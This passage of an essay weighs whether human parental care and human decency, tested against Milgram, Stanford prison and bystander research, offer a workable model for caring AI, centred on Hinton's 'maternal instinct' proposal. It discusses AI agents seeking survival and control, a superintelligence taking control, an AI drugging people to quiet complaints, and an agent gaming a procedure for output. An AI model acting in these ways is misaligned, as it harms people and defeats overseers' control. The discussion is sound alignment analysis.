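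The starting figure in this calculation also comes from humans. If AI training lacks whatever makes most people care, 99 in 100 of the resulting minds could be uncaring. The same test would still reject nine in ten of the uncaring minds, but about 91% of the minds that passed would be uncaring.

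## Parents, infants and Hinton's proposal

Most babies receive care that the children in Romania's orphanages lacked, without being able to ask for it or repay it. A newborn can't threaten its parents or do anything useful for them, yet most parents get up several times a night to feed it. No other common relationship so regularly has the stronger party arrange its life around the weaker one, so parents are the natural place to look for care that holds up despite differences in power. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has based a proposal for AI on parents' care for their infants.

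### From Las Vegas to Tenerife

Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. He expects any clever AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doesn't think people can dominate something much more intelligent than they are. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, the only model Hinton knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he thinks developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct. Hinton also said he didn't know how to do this technically, Shibu (2025) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*.

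In February 2026, Hinton still didn't know how to give AI maternal instincts. When a Canadian senator asked him how a government might encourage them, he replied, "We don't even know if it is possible," and asked for much more research. Later in the hearing, he said that some of his students arrive with a strong commitment to being moral and others don't. He said this commitment probably forms when people are quite young, and that he had no idea how to create it.

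That spring Hinton told a Toronto audience that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes him calling the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". In October he presented it at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, where, according to Magdaleno's *KI als Mutter* (2026), he contrasted the mother with an obedient assistant.

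EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* describes him wondering whether a protective disposition could persist in a system able to modify its own code. He had already answered in Las Vegas that most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This seems right for changes that the AI makes on purpose and understands. Similarly, a mother offered a pill that would stop her caring about her baby would refuse it, because she can foresee what would happen to the baby. But his answer doesn't cover unintended changes. Depression after a birth can dull a mother's feeling for her child without her choosing it, and an AI that rewrote itself to run faster might accidentally damage its own concern for people.

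### What switches a mouse from killing to caring

Neuroscientists understand parental care best in mice. A male mouse that has never mated usually attacks pups. About three weeks after he mates, when his own litter would be due, he grooms pups and carries them back to the nest.

*Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) linked this change to a group of cells in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places most of the innate social drives. The cells were active when mice of either sex looked after pups. Destroying the cells made both males and females much worse parents. Switching them on with light made virgin males stop attacking pups and groom them. The attacks also depend on scent, since virgin males with a genetic defect in detecting pheromones cared for pups instead of attacking them.

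*Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour* (Kohl et al., 2018) found that these neurons form separate pools, each projecting to a different part of the brain. Stimulating one pathway made mice groom pups more, stimulating another made them more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups, and stimulating a third made them less interested in other adults. So even in a mouse, "maternal instinct" is several mechanisms that normally operate together. An engineer could presumably copy one and miss the others, and build a machine that groomed infants well but had no motivation to reach them.

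Hormones prepare the system. Oestrogen and progesterone act on the galanin neurons during pregnancy, prolactin promotes both milk and parental behaviour, and oxytocin makes a mother's hearing more sensitive to the calls of lost pups. There is an opposing system too. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, identified cells in a neighbouring region that drive females to kill pups. Those cells and the parental ones inhibit each other, and motherhood shifts the balance. (Byrnes guessed that the brain switches between treating someone as a friend and as an enemy in a similar way.)

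Experience can partly substitute for hormones in producing parental care. Jay Rosenblatt showed in 1967 that virgin female rats, which at first avoid or ignore pups, begin to look after them after about a week in their company, even without ovaries. The rats evidently already had the capacity for this care, and exposure to pups was enough to activate it.

### Fathers and adoptive parents

Men become devoted parents too, so human care does not require pregnancy. If it did, the case would be of little use to anyone designing a machine. Gettler and colleagues (2011), in *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males*, followed 624 men in the Philippines and found that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had lower levels than fathers who did no childcare.

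Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014), in *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, scanned 89 new parents as they watched videos of their babies. The amygdala, which is involved in emotion and vigilance, responded more strongly in mothers who were the main carer than in fathers who helped out. But 48 of the parents were men in gay couples who were raising a baby without a mother, and their amygdala response was about as strong as the mothers'. Across all the fathers in the study, those who did more childcare had a closer link between the amygdala and a region that people use to interpret others' behaviour. The scans can't show whether childcare caused these differences, since men who were already more responsive may have done more of it.

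Adoptive parents care for children they did not give birth to and usually are not related to. Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007), in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, compared how much time, money and attention American families gave to children in their first years of school. Couples who had adopted gave at least as much as couples raising their biological children, and about the same once the researchers adjusted for income, education and similar factors. But adoptive parents are an unusual group, because they wanted a child enough to go through a long procedure and agencies rejected some other applicants.

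This establishes the weakest of the four claims in an encouraging setting, since a mind that learned within one lifetime can serve a far weaker being for years, even one that carries none of its genes. It doesn't show that learning under reward would produce such care in a mind without the right built-in mechanisms. Adoptive fathers never gave birth, but they have a hypothalamus, hormones that respond to babies, and ancestors whose infants died if nobody looked after them. The mouse experiments also suggest that having a clever brain and living alongside helpless creatures isn't enough to produce care, because male mice need a particular group of cells to stop them from killing pups.

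### How far the baby is in charge

Hinton's word "controlled" is too strong. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't stop her moving to another city. Its influence depends on a system in her brain that natural selection shaped. Selection favoured care because infants carry their parents' genes, and this also limited the care.

Robert Trivers worked out the limit in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose a mother can give her child another month of milk. Call the benefit to this child B and the cost to her other children, including ones she hasn't had yet, C, with both measured in chances of surviving and reproducing. She is equally related to all her children, so her genes do best if she continues as long as

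B > C

The child carries all of its own genes but shares only half of them, on average, with a full brother or sister. Its genes do best if she continues as long as

B > C/2

If B is 3 and C is 4, selection favours a mother who stops nursing and a child who protests. Only when C rises above 6 does selection favour weaning for both. With half-siblings, selection favours a child who keeps nursing as long as B > C/4, so the conflict should last longer. Trivers used this to explain the struggles over weaning in many mammals. He also expected infants, who can't win by force, to exaggerate their needs, and parents to become good at detecting the exaggeration. The crying that seems to put the baby in charge is therefore partly bargaining.

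An AI shares no genes with anyone, so it has no evolutionary reason to care about people or to limit that care. An engineer who copied the brain circuits behind parental care wouldn't have to copy its limits. But the resulting AI would differ from real parents. Hinton wants AIs to care more about us than about themselves, and selection usually didn't make mothers care that much about their children.

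Parents' care also fails when circumstances are bad enough. Most of the children in Romania's orphanages had living parents, many of whom were very poor and had little access to contraception or abortion. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has argued that a human mother's commitment to a newborn has always depended partly on how much help she can expect, and that mothers without help have often abandoned or killed their infants. In many years, babies under one have had the highest homicide rate of any age group in England and Wales, and the suspect is usually a parent. These deaths are rare, but parental care isn't fully robust across people or situations, even though selection has worked on it for as long as there have been mammals. An AI competing with other AIs for computing power might face similar pressure.

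Another weakness is that the parental instinct responds to cues, such as crying, a large head and big eyes, which normally accompany an infant's needs. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick's gape and calls trigger the same response as its own young do. Parents can also stop the cue without meeting the need. In Victorian England, parents and nurses quietened babies with Godfrey's Cordial, a syrup that contained opium, and some of the babies died. An AI whose maternal instinct consisted of wanting people to stop complaining would likewise have reason to drug them instead of meeting their needs.

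### Guardrails, hormones and simulated care

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Hinton in August 2025 that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, and he compared them to the instincts that evolution built into animals. He also suggested that people's urge to protect small, helpless creatures of other species may be a side effect of the drive to look after their own young.

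Hinton and LeCun agree that somebody has to build the care in, but they disagree about whether AI should be made to submit to humans. According to the website illuminem, Hinton told CNN that trying to make AI submit was misguided. LeCun could fairly answer that intelligence doesn't help a system escape a guardrail if it has no motive to escape. But the guardrail is hard to write. Evolution hardwired responses to cries and faces rather than a concern for "the welfare of this child", which is why cuckoo chicks can get other birds to feed them and why opium syrup could reassure parents by quieting a baby without helping it. LeCun's plan therefore needs a definition of empathy that a very capable optimiser couldn't exploit, and nobody has one.

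The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles held by privileged men*, summarises his argument and adds that simulated caring wouldn't guarantee anything once incentives changed. Hinton might dispute part of this, since he thinks AI is already conscious, as Fabbretti (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*. A better reply, which doesn't depend on consciousness, is that a baby is protected because its mother notices when it is in trouble, wants it to be safe and acts on that, even when that is bad for her. Oxytocin matters because it changes her hearing and her motives, and another mechanism could in principle do the same. Biology doesn't provide the guarantee Boran asks for either, as the virgin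 male mouse shows. Thagard's point does count against expecting the instinct to arise by itself in a machine that has none of the underlying mechanisms.

Boran's main complaint is that the metaphor is sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. The evidence on fathers partly supports her. The same neurons serve parental care in male and female mice, and men who act as main carers respond much as mothers do. Hinton could say "parental" instead of "maternal" without weakening his proposal.

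### Would people ever grow up?

A parent who serves a child's interests often has to overrule the child, as when a toddler resists a vaccination or a seat belt. One of Hinton's slides in Toronto described the aim as letting people "realize their full but rather limited potential", much as a fond parent might talk about a three-year-old. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's warning that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is how to get things done. According to Boran, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li objected to the proposal on these grounds and called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

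The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests the best answer, though she was writing about how people might raise AIs. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she describes good care as turning someone who can't yet make their own decisions into someone who can. Carers pass on their values but leave children room to reject them. On this view, a parent who keeps a capable adult dependent is doing the job badly, and an AI with good parental instincts would want people to run their own lives.

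This helps, but human parents can let go because their children catch up with them. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, so if it decided how much freedom to allow by comparing our judgement with its own, it would treat us like toddlers permanently. It would need a different standard, such as whether someone understands a choice well enough to take responsibility for it. Doctors already follow something like this standard. They know far more medicine than their patients, but a competent adult can refuse an operation that would save her life. That restraint comes from professional ethics and the law, which took a long time to establish it, and a maternal instinct wouldn't supply it.

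Hinton has also said that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". He meant this as an advantage, since people couldn't dismiss a superintelligence in any case. But children with dangerous parents survive partly because somebody else can step in, such as a grandmother, a neighbour or a court. If every AI were a copy of one with bad values, nobody else could step in to protect people.

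## Experiments in which ordinary people harm others or fail to help

Parents have months to grow attached to a baby, but most of the people they could help or hurt are strangers. Toddlers will hand a man they don't know his marker if it takes only a few seconds. In several famous experiments adults behaved much worse, and fairly slight pressures, such as a firm instruction or being late for an appointment, seemed to be enough to make them do so. If adults generally behave like this, care could develop in nearly everyone and still not be robust across situations. However, some of these experiments have held up much better than others, and popular accounts of them are often wrong.

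### Milgram's shock machine

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory at Yale University. Each participant drew lots with a likeable 47-year-old accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. Both slips said "teacher", so the participant always became the teacher and the accountant the learner. The participant watched an experimenter (really a high-school biology teacher in a grey coat) strap the accountant into a chair in the next room, then sat down at a machine with thirty switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The switches also had labels, which started at "Slight Shock", and the last two were labelled only "XXX". The participant received a 45-volt sample shock on the wrist, which was the only real shock in the experiment.

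The teacher had to test the learner on pairs of words and give him a stronger shock for each mistake. In the version psychologists usually treat as the baseline, the learner grunted, shouted protests, screamed and finally went silent. The experimenter had four scripted prompts for when the teacher hesitated, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Psychiatrists who read the plan for Milgram's obedience experiment expected about one person in 800 to continue to the maximum shock of 450 volts. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of 40 men did so in the first version, in which the learner pounded on the wall but didn't cry out. When participants could hear him protest, 25 of 40 still did.

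Those figures come from two of 23 variations, and the results of the others ranged very widely. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants. Overall, 323 people, or 43.6%, continued to the end. These are some of the variations:

| What Milgram changed | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else works the switches and the participant only reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
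| Two other teachers urge the participant to go on | 29 of 40 |
| Nothing (the learner protests from the next room) | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves after explaining the task | 9 of 40 |
| The learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
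| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Haslam and colleagues also coded 14 features of each variation and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. They used logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds,

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that a participant goes to the end. Eight features made a reliable difference. The largest effect came from leaving the strength of the shocks to the teachers, which lowered this quantity by 2.79 and so divided the odds by about 16. In the baseline version, that would bring obedience down from 62.5% to about 9%. Seeing others refuse divided the odds by about 12, and knowing the learner personally divided them by about 8. These estimates are rough, since Milgram designed his variations one at a time and tested only 20 or 40 people in each. One result even suggests that people obey a fellow participant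 more readily than a scientist, which Haslam and colleagues suspect is unreliable.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument from human care. Participants who could choose the voltage had permission to hurt a helpless stranger, and 39 of 40 stopped short of the maximum. Hardly anyone seems to have wanted to hurt him badly. Milgram also tried a version in which the experimenter told participants to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 stopped.

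Nobody could ethically run the full procedure now. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, ended his version at 150 volts, because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. In his main condition, 70% were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's. If the old pattern still held, about

0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 0.55

or a little over half, would have gone to 450 volts.

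Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used a similar short procedure in Poland. They suspected that people would be less willing to shock a learner they had taught. Of the 40 participants who only tested the learner, 36 reached 150 volts, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first taught him. This difference could easily be chance, but the experimenter had to prompt the second group more often. Sixty years after Milgram's experiments, most participants in both groups still pressed the switches up to 150 volts.

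### What the participants thought they were doing

Some participants may not have believed the shocks were real. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations that Milgram's team recorded straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants justified continuing by saying they had believed the learner wasn't really being harmed. The researchers concluded that empathy and defiance were the dominant reactions, and that obedience was based on common-sense judgements about the situation.

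Some participants probably did doubt that the shocks were real, but anyone who has just shocked a screaming man thirty times has a strong reason to say afterwards that he hadn't believed it. The visible distress of many participants doesn't settle the matter either, though people often cite it as proof that they did believe it. Grzyb and Dolinski mention virtual reality experiments in which participants also became very stressed, even though they presumably knew that the victim was a computer graphic.

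Another reassessment concerns whether the participants who went to the end were obeying instructions. For each shock, participants were supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings from versions close to the baseline. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that none of the participants who went to the end followed these steps throughout. They broke the procedure in 48.4% of their sequences of steps, compared with 30.6% for the people who eventually refused, counting only the time before they refused.

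Participants most often broke the procedure by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. He couldn't have heard it, so he was bound to fail and get another shock. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that obedient participants did this in 28.7% of the sequences in which the learner protested, and those who later refused to continue did it in 9.4%. The experimenter rarely corrected participants who broke the procedure.

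This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hurt the learner out of devotion to science. Haslam and Reicher (a different Haslam) proposed something like that in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), which argues that people do harm when they identify with an authority who presents vicious acts as virtuous. In response, Grzyb and Dolinski cite a study that found just as much obedience when the experimenter described the research as a commercial marketing test.

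Milgram thought that participants entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out somebody else's will and no longer felt fully responsible. But when he asked them afterwards to divide the responsibility, the obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Participants also seem to have resisted direct orders. Robbins notes that nobody continued after the fourth prompt, the only one of the four that was a direct order. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that this prompt also broke the experimenter's promise that participants could leave.

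A more mundane explanation is that people want to avoid confrontation. To stop, a participant usually had to tell a scientist to his face that they wouldn't do what he asked. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of Milgram's variations in which an average of about 55% of participants went to the end when stopping required such a confrontation, compared with about 11% when it didn't. Even if embarrassment explains most of that gap, the result still reflects badly on human decency, because a man's screams should matter more than an awkward moment.

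### The Stanford prison

The University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* retells the usual story of the experiment. In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or inmates in a mock prison. By the second day the guards were tormenting their prisoners, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study on day six. He concluded that the role of guard had been enough to make ordinary students cruel.

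For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) examined the archives, interviewed 15 participants and came to doubt that the study had much scientific merit. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) describes archival evidence that the researchers coached the guards to create boredom, fear and a sense of powerlessness, down to details such as blindfolds and strip searches. In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'* cites an 18-minute recording of a meeting between the "warden", who worked with Zimbardo, and a reluctant guard. In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, psychologists discuss the tapes and conclude that merely giving people the role of guard did not make them cruel.

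In the BBC Prison Study, a later experiment, nobody coached the guards. The guards failed to establish control, and the participants organised themselves on more equal terms, though knowing that television cameras were filming them may have restrained them. So the Stanford study is poor evidence that power over prisoners corrupts people within days. It shows at most that some young men will mistreat others when the people in charge want them to, which Milgram had already shown with better records.

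Lönnqvist thinks that psychologists generally favor gloomy results. In three widely used textbooks, he counted about four times as many pages in chapters on conformity, prejudice, aggression and similar topics as in chapters on helping and cooperation. His sorting is debatable, since children also learn kind habits by conforming. But researchers, editors and teachers selected the famous experiments partly for shock value, so they are a skewed sample for estimating human decency.

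### Late for a talk on the Good Samaritan

In a December 1970 experiment reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), students at Princeton Theological Seminary walked one at a time to a neighbouring building to record a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass an injured traveller and an outcast stops to help him, and the others about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they were late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, coughing and groaning.

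Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped in some way, even if they only mentioned the man to somebody, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. With 40 students in total, these percentages correspond to 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10. If hurry made no difference, a gap at least this large, in this direction, between the unhurried and late students would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Hurry therefore probably matters, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

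Of the students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped the man, compared with 29% of those with the other topic. The experiment is famous for the students in the first group who stepped over him. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of thinking about the parable.

Darley and Batson also measured the students' reasons for being religious, which didn't predict who would help. Among those who did help, students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on helping after the man had said he was fine. Some tried to take him for coffee. He worried that the next student was about to arrive, and had to ask them several times before they left.

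Most of the hurried students said later that they had noticed someone who might need help. Some realized this only after they had passed him, while others arrived looking anxious and seem to have decided not to stop. Darley and Batson point out that these students were rushing because another person was waiting for them. They suggest that "conflict, rather than callousness" can explain why they walked on.

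### A dime in a telephone box

Alice Isen and Paula Levin tested an even smaller influence in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, and a woman dropped an armful of papers in front of each person leaving the booth. According to *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), 88% of the people who had found a dime helped her, compared with 4% of the others.

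Taken at face value, this means that almost nobody will help a stranger pick up papers without a small stroke of luck first, which is hard to believe. The experiment involved only 41 people. Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated it in 1974 and found no such effect. Levin and Isen reported a related result in *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, using a stamped letter that somebody seemed to have left behind. Weyant and Clark (1976) tried that version in *Dimes and Helping*, and people who had found a dime were no more likely to post the letter. Good moods may well make people somewhat kinder, but the size of the original effect was probably a fluke.

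### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

Research on bystanders began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched for half an hour and done nothing, an account that historians and psychologists now question. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, and during the conversation one of them seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening and 31% among those who thought four others were.

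This is usually a story about people in crowds caring less. For the victim, it matters more whether anybody helps. If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If bystanders acted independently, the chance that at least one would help is about 86% for two bystanders at 62% each and about 84% for five at 31% each. The victim would have been almost exactly as safe as with a single bystander, although each person in the larger group was much less likely to act.

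People also usually help in real emergencies. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander did something to calm the conflict or help a victim, such as pulling an aggressor away. The rate didn't differ reliably between the three cities, even though people consider central Cape Town much less safe. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by roughly 2.6.

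Earlier studies had found much lower rates. One, based on official case files from the early 1980s, found that bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, but such files leave out a great deal. Philpot and colleagues may have overestimated the rate, because they counted a calming gesture with open hands as an intervention. But their footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only shouted at the fighters to stop. The cameras also covered city centres with many bars, which may not be typical.

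On average, 3.76 of about 16 bystanders intervened in each conflict, so roughly three quarters did nothing that the coders could count. Some of them no doubt saw that others were already handling it. Still, a street can be fairly safe even if most of the people on it don't step in, provided that they differ from one another. As with the thousand minds, sixteen copies of one hesitant person would help much less.

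### The argument against character

Around the turn of the century, two American philosophers used experiments like these to attack the idea that people have virtues. Gilbert Harman published the argument in 1999, and John Doris developed it at length in his book *Lack of Character* (2002). They represent situationism, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person with a broad virtue such as compassion behaves compassionately across many kinds of situation, including situations that differ only in trivial ways.
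2. If most people had such virtues, trivial changes in a situation would make little difference to how many people behave well.
3. Experiments show that trivial changes make a very large difference.
4. So most people don't have broad virtues.

Harman went further and doubted that there is good evidence for any ordinary character traits. Doris allowed that people may have narrow traits, which are stable but tied to particular circumstances. For example, when he is in a good mood and has time, someone might dependably help people who drop things, but you could predict little from this about how he behaves when a colleague is being bullied.

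The third premise depends on trivial changes in circumstances that have large effects, and there are fewer examples of these than there seemed to be in 1999. The dime is trivial, but it probably has no large effect. A scientist who keeps telling you to continue clearly has a large effect, but it isn't obvious that a compassionate person should find him easy to ignore. The best remaining example is the hurried seminarians, but the two groups that differed most included only 18 people in total. Most of these experiments also observed each person only once. They show that a change of circumstances alters how many people help, but finding out whether the same individuals are kind from one situation to the next requires repeated observations.

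Gopal Sreenivasan and Rachana Kamtekar have each argued that situationists infer too much from what participants did. People have many values, and in these experiments at least two of them usually conflict. The late seminarian owed something to the man in the doorway, but also to the assistant who was waiting for him. Milgram's participants had agreed to help with a study and had reason to trust a university. On this view, character includes how someone weighs such claims, and a single act can't show that the person gave one of them no weight. The 2023 study *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* includes this conflict in its definition of obedience, which requires that the person find the demand immoral and feel torn about it.

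This reply works well for the seminarians, since the man in the doorway might have been drunk or asleep, but less well for participants in Milgram's experiment who continued at 300 volts. They may have weighed the learner's screams against their promise to the experimenter and given the promise too much weight.

Julia Annas replies that philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle never expected virtue to be common. She compares it to a practical skill that takes years of practice and thought, so it is no more surprising that most people lack it than that most people can't play the violin well. This defends the theory of virtue, but it doesn't help optimists about AI. Their case depends on care developing reliably in ordinary brains, and a disposition that requires decades of deliberate effort doesn't develop that way. At most, Annas supports the weakest claim, that minds with robust care are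 possible.

Christian Miller thinks that most people have mixed traits rather than virtues or vices. These are real and lasting dispositions to help in some circumstances and to do harm in others, and they are switched on and off by factors such as guilt, mood and fear of embarrassment. His view fits the evidence best because it explains why nearly all of Milgram's participants stopped early when the choice was theirs, and why most went on when stopping meant a confrontation. It also predicts that people will look kind or cruel depending on the circumstances tested.

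### Caring about someone and hurting him anyway

The argument from human care doesn't require people always to act on their care, so perhaps Milgram's participants cared about the learner all along and failed only in what they did. Suppose that a participant stops when

c > a

where c is how much he minds hurting the learner and a is how much he dreads defying the experimenter. When participants chose the voltage themselves, a was close to zero, and 39 of 40 stopped short. With an experimenter at their side, a was much larger, and only 15 of 40 did. Nobody's c has to differ between the two versions.

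This defence of the optimists' premise has some force, but less than it seems to. The version in which participants chose for themselves shows only that nearly everyone gave the learner's welfare some weight (c was above zero). How much weight they gave it depends on what they would give up for the learner, and many apparently wouldn't give up being polite. The problem is partly in how people act, but their care for strangers is also often weak.

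Even if the participants cared about the learner and failed only to act on it, that would be little reassurance about a powerful AI system. If the wires had been live, a participant who felt terrible would have hurt the learner as badly as one who felt nothing. AI designers might also build the same conflict between empathy and obedience into their systems. LeCun's two main guardrails are empathy and submission to humans, which conflicted in Milgram's laboratory. In the baseline version, submission outweighed empathy in 25 of 40 cases. The two signals that Byrnes would copy first would also conflict there. Sympathy Reward would favour sparing the man in the next room, whereas Approval Reward would favour obeying the experimenter, whose displeasure the participant could see.

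An AI might not share these human weaknesses. For example, it might have no fear of embarrassment and never be late. But it could have other weaknesses that nobody has thought to test, such as sensitivity to the wording of a request. Robbins compares the obedient participants to an AI agent that is told to follow a procedure carefully but gradually infers from its user's silence that only the output matters.

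An engineer would still want to know whether an AI's values failed or only its actions, because the remedies differ. An AI that doesn't care about people needs different training. One that cares but gives way under pressure might behave well if it could refuse without penalty, or if it worked alongside separately trained systems that were willing to refuse. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two other teachers refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants obeyed to the end. But these remedies depend on someone else controlling the AI's circumstances, and an AI much more powerful than the people around it would increasingly control its own.

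## How consistent and lasting moral traits and values are

Unlike Milgram, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the same people repeatedly. In the 1920s they gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of getting caught. In one test the children marked their own papers, unaware that the researchers had already copied their answers. In another they worked on puzzles from boxes that also contained coins.

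*Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter, reports that Hartshorne and May found a correlation of only about 0.20 between children's honesty in one situation and their honesty in another. A correlation of 0 would mean that honesty in one situation didn't help predict honesty in another, and 1 would mean that the children kept exactly the same relative positions. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest in particular situations and have no general trait of honesty.

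Doris, who later used evidence like this to argue against broad virtues, distinguishes stability from consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) explains. A trait is stable if someone shows it whenever much the same situation recurs, and consistent if they also show it in very different situations. If a girl cheats at arithmetic every week but never steals, her dishonesty is stable but inconsistent. Doris's doubts are about consistency, which care needs as well as stability if it is to be robust across situations.

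Walter Mischel extended the point to personality in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that correlations between behaviour in one situation and another, or between a personality test and behaviour, seldom exceeded 0.30, or at most 0.40. Funder replies in *The Person-Situation Debate* that 0.40 isn't small, because a test with that correlation would raise the success rate of a prediction from 50% by chance to about 70%. Funder and Daniel Ozer also converted the results of some classic experiments on circumstances into correlations. Hurry had a correlation of −0.39 with helping, and having the authority figure nearby had a correlation of 0.36 with obedience. The typical effect of circumstances in social psychology experiments is only 0.21. Correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 therefore don't show that traits matter less than circumstances.

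This is a good reply to Mischel, but it isn't very reassuring. Suppose a trait and a circumstance are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with what somebody does. Together they account for 0.4² + 0.4² = 32% of the variation in behaviour, so you could know both and still often be wrong about what the person will do.

### Why averages are steadier than single acts

In 1979 Seymour Epstein answered Mischel by arguing that single acts are noisy and averages are much less so. Suppose a child's honesty on any occasion is her usual level plus the accidents of the day, such as a bad night's sleep or a teacher who looks away. If two single acts have a correlation of r, the usual level accounts for a share r of the variation and accidents account for the remaining 1 − r. When you average k acts, the good and bad days partly cancel out, so the accidents contribute only (1 − r)/k. The reliability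 of the average is the correlation you would expect between it and the average of k other acts:

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula. With a correlation of 0.2 between single acts, as Hartshorne and May found, and 25 acts, it gives

(25 × 0.2) / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 5 / 5.8 ≈ 0.86

Five acts would give 0.56, and a hundred would give 0.96. So even the low correlations from the 1920s are compatible with large and lasting differences in how honest children are overall.

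The same model also explains why Mischel found a ceiling. Even if you knew a child's usual level exactly, its correlation with her next act would be only

√r = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

Testing someone more wouldn't help predict a single act, because chance circumstances also affect that act. If honesty follows a bell curve, a person whose usual level of honesty is higher than that of 99 people in 100 will still, on about one occasion in eight, act less honestly than the average person usually does. Their average over 25 occasions will almost never fall below the average person's usual level.

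The formula assumes all the acts come from the same pool. Twenty-five arithmetic tests measure cheating at arithmetic very well, but they are much less useful for predicting what a child will do with a box of coins. Epstein himself warned that inappropriate averaging can lose information and even make a measure less reliable.

### Ordinary weeks and weekends

In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, Fleeson (2004) argues that both sides of the debate were right. In the studies he describes, people carried electronic organisers and rated their current behaviour several times a day on five traits, including agreeableness, which covers kindness. A typical person's behaviour varied about as much as their emotions did, and more than people's averages differed from each other. But those averages hardly changed, with a typical correlation of about 0.9 between one week and another.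 Fleeson later developed these findings into whole trait theory, which describes a trait as the full spread of a person's behaviour, with a centre that stays much the same.

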